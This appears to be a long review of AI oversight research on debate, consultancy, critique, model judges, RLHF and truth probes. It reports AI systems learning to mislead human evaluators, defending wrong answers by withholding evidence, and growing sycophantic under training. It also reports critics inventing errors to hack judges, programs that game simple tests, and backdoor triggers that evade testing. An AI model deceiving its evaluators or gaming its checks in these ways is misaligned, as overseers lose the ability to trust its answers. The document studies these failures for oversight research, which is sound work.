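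Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo act as a consultant, arguing for the right option in some sessions and the wrong one in others, over three rounds of up to 300 words each. Software marked which quotations matched the story. Human judges were right 78% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, was right 54% of the time. The researchers then read every session in which a person had chosen wrongly. In 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that refuted it, even when the judge asked.

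If a judge asks whether the navigator ever looked at the fuel figures and the consultant offers no evidence, there may be no such scene, or the consultant may be hiding it. Asking more questions often doesn't show which is true.

Judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues made consultants more skilful by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and having another model select the most persuasive. This selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, possibly because the underlying model already argued well for true answers and had more room to improve at defending false ones.

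Assigning a system the wrong answer to defend may exaggerate the problem, because in ordinary use a system defends an answer it chose itself. Elasky and colleagues therefore used open consultancy, in which the system produces its own solution and argues for it. The defence helped judges recognise correct solutions but also made them more willing to accept wrong ones. A judge who hears only the case for an answer tends to accept it, whether or not the advocate is trying to mislead.

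### Two advocates

In a study by Khan and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time and the model judge 76%. Transcripts were limited to 900 words in both debate and consultancy, so debate's advantage did not come from giving judges more to read. The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions. People without evidence were right 60% of the time, but that figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the ten-point gap between consultancy and debate is the more reliable comparison.

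The causes of wrong verdicts also changed. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter. In 26%, that debater had not properly answered the opponent's arguments, and in 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Debate therefore depends on the honest debater's competence. If the debater arguing for "yes" never finds the log scene, the judge sees two plausible cases and may choose the wrong one.

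Accuracy rose when debaters became more persuasive but fell when consultants did. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models and found that the better a debater was at winning, the larger its advantage when it had the correct answer. This supports the claim of Irving and colleagues, at least for stories with verifiable quotations. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could only quote, because free argument gave the dishonest side more chances to lie.

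These results are from 2023 models that developers had trained to be helpful and honest, and the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not work with deceptive models.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the country paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably pick the false statement. In each experimental group, about half the participants held the correct general belief and half held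 the wrong one.

Each participant chose a statement, read an exchange and chose again. In debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each spoke three times, using at most 100 words per turn. In consultancies, one copy argued for an assigned statement and answered questions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). With consultancy, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, although participants became more confident.

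The groups started ten points apart, which weakens the comparison. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers from 92 people after debate and 39 from 80 after consultancy, a difference that could easily arise by chance. People who are guessing also tend to drift back towards 50% when they guess again, so a group that starts at 41.3% will probably improve a little whatever it reads. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it with each other, provides better support. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not significant after correction (p = 0.118). Together, these results suggest a real but modest benefit, well below what people achieved when debaters could quote a story.

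Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that participants would not have strong opinions. The debates corrected many more beliefs than they reversed, which is encouraging given the worry that people believe what they want to hear. However, the experiment does not show what happens when a judge cares about the answer. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists in the ten fields checked them.

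A judge's confidence after a debate helps identify which verdicts are more likely to be correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. In Khan and colleagues' debates, verdicts that met the same threshold covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate.

### Model judges of a debate

Results for model judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models, most of which already knew many of the answers:

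| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

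The researchers then instructed models to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief. The debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it started with. Its accuracy in choosing the true statement fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with an incorrect belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with an incorrect belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Such results are hard to interpret because the researchers told models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

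Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. That would explain why GPT-4-Turbo improved so much with debates about stories it had not been shown, while models that could already answer the science questions improved little, but not why some got worse. When a model has the right answer and switches to the wrong one after reading a debate, the false side's arguments have influenced its answer more than the information it already had.

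Model judges also have biases, some of which an evaluator can remove. Khan and colleagues found that the judges preferred longer arguments and that swapping the positions of the two answers could reverse a verdict. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in both the original verdict and the reversed one. The judges also sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Strict word limits address the length bias, and judging every debate in both orders addresses the position bias, but the misplaced trust in quotations is harder to fix.

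Using several judges improves accuracy more when the judges are people than when they are models. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts, giving confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The same method produced no significant gain for panels of Claude Sonnet 4. When three copies of the model discussed a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority switched to the wrong answer. Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

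### One independent critique

A critique requires less text than a debate. The judge sees the question, the proposed answer and one assessment by a critic, who may agree or disagree with the answer. Unlike a debate opponent, the critic does not have to attack a correct answer.

Elasky and colleagues tested this alongside longer exchanges, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that transforms one grid of coloured squares into another. A program can check the solutions to both. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

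They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. For each class of solution, correct and incorrect,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false inclusions + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

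Debate, in which a critique is followed by further exchanges, improved on open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The researchers also examined the judges' written reasoning for correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem instead of summarising what the speakers said.

| Speakers and judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
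|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, mostly because the judge did better at consultancy.

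Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge working alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of taking them on trust. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

With only five pairs, this is just a plausible hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one holds. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, so even a diligent judge would have learned little from it. The critic's ability may therefore explain the whole pattern, although a judge who doesn't check anything is still a poor choice.

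Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that improved, judges who read only the proposed solution and that message gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate on 94–99% of problems. The later exchanges made no measurable difference, probably because the first message already gave the judge a specific objection to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. In those three pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so a judge who reads a critique is unlikely to do much better than the critic.

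With the critique, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. When critics made mistakes, they usually endorsed a wrong solution and seldom invented an objection to a correct one. The error to expect from this procedure is therefore that the critic overlooks a mistake and the judge takes its approval as confirmation.

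Programming problems and puzzles suit the method unusually well because a program gave the researchers the correct verdicts and the judge could test an objection by working through an example. A judge of the navigator's story can confirm that a quotation is genuine but can't search the rest of the text for a scene that changes its meaning. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that the method would extend to questions without such checks. Still, one critique takes less work than a full debate, so an evaluator could try it first.

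### Counter-evidence that a judge sets aside

Debate and critique both assume that a judge will use opposing evidence when it is presented. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested this assumption with AVeriTeC, a collection of factual claims and evidence about them. A judge can rule that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. Xu took 150 claims whose evidence annotators had labelled as conflicting and counted how often model judges instead ruled that the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

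A panel of three model judges, deciding by majority, did so on 28 of the 150 claims (18.7%). Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of them. The instructions described when to use the "conflicting" label, forbade judges to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three examples. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel ruled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

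Xu asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges whose replies met validity conditions set in advance said yes on about two thirds of the claims where they had earlier picked a side. On claims where picking a side had been correct, they reported a conflict less than 12% of the time. These two models could often identify the counter-evidence when asked, even though their verdicts had ignored it.

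The judges were about as likely to choose a side when the evidence was insufficient as when it conflicted, which suggests a general tendency to give a verdict even when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Asking a judge to break down the evidence before ruling reduced this error, but partly because the judge began to label one-sided evidence as conflicting.

Some of these verdicts may be defensible. For example, a judge could reasonably read the claim about masks as a claim about people in general and consider it refuted. The exact percentages also depend on the dataset, because Xu did not complete an independent check of the "conflicting" labels and the AVeriTeC paper does not report how well annotators agreed on that label. The replies in the fresh conversations are stronger evidence because they show whether each judge's verdict matches its own reading of the same material.

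So placing the log scene beside the navigator's later protestations may not be enough. If asked, a model judge could recognise that the excerpts conflict, yet still answer the original question with a confident "no". An evaluator should let the judge answer "cannot tell" and ask about the conflicting excerpts in a separate conversation.

### Testing a judge under four conditions

An evaluator can find out which of these mistakes a particular judge makes before relying on it. The test needs questions with known answers, two options for each, and one text for the true option and one for the false. The texts from the matched design will do. The judge answers under four conditions, and the evaluator records the share of correct verdicts in each:

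1. a₀: no evidence.
2. a_T: only the text for the true answer.
3. a_F: only the text for the false answer.
4. a_B: both texts.

The difference a_T − a₀ is how much honest evidence raises accuracy, and a₀ − a_F is how much misleading evidence lowers it. If an advocate is equally likely to defend either answer, accuracy with one advocate is the average (a_T + a_F) / 2. The value of hearing both sides is a_B minus that average. Khan and colleagues used the same four conditions, with debate as the last, but their advocates also responded to each other and to questions.

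These invented results show why all four numbers matter:

| Evidence | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 92% |
| True answer only | 95% | 80% | 93% |
| False answer only | 20% | 52% | 91% |
| Both | 62% | 78% | 92% |

Judge A scores very well when the evidence is honest, but it accepts almost any text it is given, and seeing evidence for both sides instead of one raises its accuracy by only 4.5 points. Judge B resists most of the misleading texts and gains 12 points from seeing both sides. Judge C has the highest score in three of the four conditions, but it could evidently answer the questions without the evidence, so we can infer very little from its results about how it would handle a question it couldn't answer. The evaluator should choose Judge B, or test Judge C again on newly written stories.

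As in the matched design, each person should see a story only once. A model judge can see the same story under every condition if it starts a new conversation for each verdict, and it should see each pair of answers in both orders. The texts should stay the same when they appear together, so that any change in the verdict comes from adding the opponent. With 300 questions per condition and accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about

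1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 5 percentage points,

so smaller differences between judges shouldn't decide the choice.

The evaluator should count "cannot tell" separately from right and wrong verdicts, and add some questions that the story leaves open. A judge who never answers "cannot tell" to those questions will probably also pick a side when the evidence conflicts. Before using a critic, the evaluator should have it mark the same answers as right or wrong without help. If its accuracy is no higher than a₀, the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that its critiques will not be worth reading. To test whether the judge checks objections, the evaluator can include a few critiques that rely on quotations marked as unverified, and count how often the judge accepts them.

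The false texts need the most care, because almost any judge would look reliable if the lies were as clumsy as GPT-4's in the sessions run by Michael and colleagues. The evaluator should have the most persuasive author available write several versions of each false text, then measure a_F and a_B with the version that most often misleads a separate group of judges.

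## Training a system against its judges

The judges in the previous section mostly assessed systems that did not change in response to their verdicts. When developers use the verdicts as a reward, the system can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a judge who was reliable before training may not be afterwards.

### When a false answer earns more

A reward for truth pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A reward for approval pays according to the judge's opinion:

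reward for answer y = probability that the judge accepts y.

The two rewards are the same only if the judge is always right. These invented figures show how they can differ for the question of whether the navigator knew about the fuel:

| Answer | Reward for truth | Reward for approval |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with the log scene quoted and explained | 1 | 0.90 |
| "Yes", stated plainly | 1 | 0.60 |
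| "No", argued convincingly | 0 | 0.75 |
| "No", stated plainly | 0 | 0.30 |

A system gets the most reward by telling the truth if it can find and explain the log scene. But if it represents the answer as yes and cannot defend that answer well, it gets more reward by arguing convincingly for no.

How far such a system shifts towards the false answer depends on how hard developers train it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model that has learned from people's preferences scores the system's answers. Training maximises this score minus a penalty for departing from the original model. At the optimum, the probability of answer y is proportional to

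p₀(y) × e^(β × r(y)),

where p₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose the system starts by giving the plain "yes" 80% of the time and the convincing "no" 20% of the time:

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that are false | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 63% |
| 10 | 53% | 68% |
| 20 | 83% | 73% |

A developer who saw only the last column would think the system was improving.

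The same calculation applies to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, such as the thesis writer's belief in the navigator's innocence. Shapira and colleagues prove that light training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it. They often found this difference in their experiments, and it changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

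Under heavier training, the average can be a poor guide because a few rare false answers with very high rewards may come to dominate. A system that stays accurate after light training could therefore become less accurate with more. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. But developers have to know which behaviour to penalise, so this penalty will not stop a system from learning other kinds of convincing falsehood.

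### Human judges before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes answers harder for people to judge. They taught Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, to imitate the answers and arguments that Michael and colleagues had collected. They then trained it with RLHF on two-option questions about the QuALITY stories. The task-specific reward came from a model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these stories. The general reward came from a model trained on data from a public website where users compare chatbots' replies.

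For 250 questions, 35 people judged answers from the trained and untrained versions of the model, without knowing which version had written each answer. They could consult the story for each question, but they had only three minutes per question and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens.

| | Task-specific reward: before → after | General reward: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
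| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The second row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. With the task-specific reward, people made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. They accepted 6.0 percentage points more answers after training with this reward and 9.4 points more after training with the general one, but the answers were hardly more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which treats the experiment as evidence that RLHF rewards persuasion, reports a 1.8-point fall in correctness and the same 9.4-point rise in approval.

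Evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so less effort does not explain the difference. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

However, a later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raises serious doubts about the training setup. They inspected the code and found that the reward models scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The system in training received only a short opening fragment of each story, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these fragments did not contain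 enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the system learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the system and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and made the system argue before it answered. With these changes, training on the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy near 50% in the original experiment.

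In another run, they kept the newer model but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues blame the original reward hacking (earning more reward without doing the task better) entirely on the missing text, but this run contradicts that. The missing text seems to explain why the system did not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the answer format must have contributed to the decline in accuracy.

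According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often work with limited information too. The 2024 paper does not mention this choice. The reply is reasonable for the judge, since the hardest questions are those where a judge cannot check the source, but it is less convincing for the system. A model that has read only the opening of the navigator's story may have no belief about what she knew, in which case a confident "no" would be a bluff, not a lie as Ren and colleagues use the word. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether training makes a system withhold answers it has.

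The reanalysis is also incomplete, because it did not repeat the human study and tested only the general reward. The larger rise in human error, from 42.9% to 58.5%, came from the task-specific reward, although that reward model also lacked the story.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that approval can rise while answers become more misleading. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48%. In one of the paper's benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims, also became more frequent. Together with the reanalysis, this suggests that training for approval is most dangerous when the judge cannot check an answer and the system cannot easily get it right. When the judge and the system both have the source, answering correctly may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

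### Adding a critic to the training

Developers can give the judge more information by training the system in a debate. If a critic quotes the log scene in reply to the convincing "no", the judge might accept that answer with probability 0.35 instead of 0.75. The critic would also attack the plain "yes", and might reduce its acceptance probability from 0.60 to 0.50. The true answer would then earn more than the false one. The false answer led by 0.15 before the critic spoke, so the critic has to lower the false answer's probability by at least 0.15 more than it lowers the true answer's.

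Early work trained models to defend assigned answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when developers trained the debaters to win. But each debater had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so the experiment could not show whether a system would choose better answers for itself.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play two roles. The solver answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic writes a short reply to the solution. A weaker model, which does not change during training, judges each exchange eight times. The solver's reward is r, the share of verdicts that accept the solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The researchers used an answer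 key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where it supplied the reward.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Accuracy as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The last column matters more than this two-point gain, which is small. Developers cannot see when accuracy peaks on questions without an answer key, so they will probably train past that point.

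To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. For example, a judge who accepts 65 of 70 right answers and 10 of 30 wrong ones scores 0.63. If training leads it to accept 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 75% to 96% while its score falls to 0.20.

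Without a critic, the judge's score fell steadily as the solver's reward rose, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's score remained stable for much longer.

Some of that stability may have come from slower training. When the researchers added a critic, they cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training is less likely to explain the results with a weaker judge, whose reasoning the researchers limited. That judge's score held up better with a critic than without one, and better still when the solver could also reply to the critic. With that reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic and the normal judge.

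### What the critic learns

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long replies and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that this kind of judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training. Limits of up to 150 words kept judge hacking from becoming dominant, but they can leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

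The critic did not become honest either. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to argue as strongly as possible against every solution. After training, both behaved the same way and rarely conceded, because they were rewarded only for defeating the solver. When the judge was weak, they often invented errors. The solver's answers may therefore become more accurate while the critic's objections become less trustworthy. An evaluator should not treat a trained critic as the independent critic in the previous section, who was free to agree.

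Wells and colleagues (2026) saw this more clearly in a similar experiment. Carro and colleagues, whose own debates involved no training, report that accuracy on mathematics rose but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues add that the critic exploited the judge by raising spurious objections.

The solver's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but under the critic's influence comes to accept only 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 86% to 50%. Yet a right answer still earns 0.3 more on average than a wrong one, so training still favors right answers. Such a judge can be useful in training but would be little help to a person deciding whether to rely on a particular answer.

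It is hard to say why the judge held up better for Kenton and colleagues, because the experiments differ in several ways. They point out that the model used by Wells and colleagues had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began, and that its hidden reasoning was limited to 768 tokens.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues also cite Gould and others (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of several drafts and found that criticism improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic as well added little.

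Another approach is to train the judge. In prover–verifier training, a prover learns to write solutions that a verifier accepts, while the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues tested something close to the verifier's half by training their critic model with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge of the correct verdict, so having the right verdict was not enough to persuade the judge.

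Training a verifier this way requires answers labelled as true or false, and those labels are missing for questions that people cannot check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a related game where an estimator assesses competing provers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

All these experiments measured accuracy or persuasion, not honesty itself. In the run that came closest to testing honesty, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but the reward gradually overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because the solver only had to ignore a prompt. They did not test a system that had become deceptive through earlier training.

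### Training on the failures an adversary finds

In the other form of adversarial training, developers retrain the system on questions that an adversary has found, such as one from the thesis writer who needs the navigator to be innocent. If they reward the system only for giving him the same answer as in a neutral conversation, it can say yes in both conversations or no in both. Saying no in both would hide the lie from the two-setting test without making the system more honest. Developers can avoid this problem by rewarding the correct answer, but only if someone knows what it is.

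Even with correct labels, fixing the failures that an adversary has found says little about the ones it has missed. Suppose that after several rounds of training, developers try 300 new questions and find no dishonest answers. If those questions are a random sample of what users ask, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate of dishonest answers is below

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A system with a dishonesty rate just under that 1% limit would give nearly 10,000 dishonest answers to a million questions. An adversary's questions are not a random sample, so an adversarial search that finds no dishonest answers does not support even this bound. Smith and colleagues describe a model that answers wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, which would pass every test in which nobody used that name.

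The mathematics experiment shows that a system's results on its training questions can overstate how well it does on new ones, even when both are of the same kind. Kenton and colleagues divided their problems at random between training and testing. When the answer key supplied the reward, the system earned noticeably more on the training problems than on the new ones. This gap was much larger than with a judge's reward, and it grew when the researchers used fewer problems. The answer key still produced the most accurate system on new problems, so training on known answers does help there, but by less than the training results suggest. Failures found by one adversary will usually be fewer and less varied than a random sample, so the gap could well be wider for a system trained on them.

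New tests can also give false reassurance if they resemble the old ones. In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Human evaluators then checked the programs with their own tests, which the model had not seen. Incorrect programs typically failed the first of these tests before training, but some passed all of them after training. In one example, the trained model's program satisfied the evaluator but passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% and was easier to identify as wrong.

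Across the whole experiment, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have inflated the effect. Still, the model had learned to pass simple tests, including new ones, without learning to write correct programs.

A system trained against lies that one adversary found could pass new questions from the same adversary and still lie on other kinds of questions. Developers can check for this by leaving one kind of failure out of the training entirely, such as every question in which a character's words contradict her earlier actions. If the system still answers those questions dishonestly as often as before, the training has fixed only the kinds of failure it included.

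## Training a probe on answers labelled true or false

An argument that the navigator is innocent can persuade a judge without changing a probe's score. But the probe has to learn from labelled answers, and the labels often match other patterns besides truth.

### Fitting the probe

The evaluator first collects labelled answers. For a lie detector, the labels must separate lies from honest mistakes, so *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

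Finding enough lies can take many questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B science exam questions from users who claimed expertise and named the answer they favoured. The model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user 8.5% of the time. At that rate, an evaluator who wants 600 lies has to ask about 7,000 questions.

The next step is to run the answers through the model and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. Ying and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of the answer at layer 33 of 80. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) take the last token of each statement and repeat the test at every layer. A third option is to use the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

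The evaluator then fits a logistic regression. Let yᵢ be 1 if answer i is false and 0 if it is true, and let pᵢ be the probe's score for that answer, from the formula for a linear probe in the first section. Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ wⱼ².

The first sum is large when the probe gives confident scores that are wrong. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without the penalty, many different sets of weights would usually fit the training data perfectly. For example, one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces 4,096 numbers per token, while Poulis and colleagues had 1,116 training statements for each of their simplest tasks.

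To see how the finished probe scores an answer, suppose that it uses only three activations, with weights 0.9, −1.1 and 0.4 and b = −0.6. The system tells the thesis writer that the navigator did not know, and the three activations are 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8. The score is

1 / (1 + e^−(0.9 × 1.2 + 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6)) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.35) ≈ 0.79.

The probe therefore estimates a 79% chance that this answer is false. This estimate is only meaningful for answers that resemble the training data.

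### Setting a threshold

The evaluator should set the threshold using honest answers kept out of training. If there are 200 of these answers and a 5% false positive rate is tolerable, the evaluator picks the threshold that ten of them exceed. If that threshold is 0.70, the probe flags the "no" about the navigator. The evaluator then measures the AUROC, the false positive rate and the share of lies the probe misses on a third set of answers, because the threshold already fits the quirks of the second set. Stricter thresholds need more data. If the probe flags 2 of 200 new honest answers, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

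All the questions about one story should go into the same set, whether training or test. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained probes to detect whether a prompt contained an instruction to lie. Their AUROC was between 0.99 and 1.00 when the test examples shared scenarios with the training examples, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the scenarios and the wording of the instruction were new. The second setup also had fewer training examples, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

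Mistakes in setting the threshold can badly distort a result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Even with a sound threshold, a probe can rank answers well but catch no lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on cases where Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it could answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of the model's replies to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the 139 lies. They also set a separate threshold for each of five datasets, so that the probe flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers. On average it caught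 32% of the lies, and the best of the six detectors they compared caught 47%.

### What the labels leave open

Jayabahu uses a game to show how a probe can pass every ordinary check and still measure something other than truth. A system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Under the rules, the model should answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. The model replies with a single letter, and the code that links letters to values changes every round, so the letter alone does not reveal which value the model is reporting.

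This probe is trained to predict the secret value, not whether a particular answer is false. An evaluator could compare its prediction with the value the model states, much as Ren and colleagues compare a model's belief with its statement.

| Who asks | Secret value (truth) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the evaluator trains the probe only on conversations with allies, perhaps because nobody has yet caught the model lying. In the first two rows, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same. An evaluator would therefore enter the same labels into the same formula, and get the same weights, whether they wanted a probe for the truth or for the prescribed answer. More conversations with allies cannot show which of the two the probe measures, however accurate it is on them.

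The difference appears only with rivals, where the two labels are opposites. AUROC counts pairs that contain one round with a secret value of 1 and one with a value of 0. Whenever the probe ranks such a pair correctly for the truth, it ranks it wrongly for the prescribed answer, so

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

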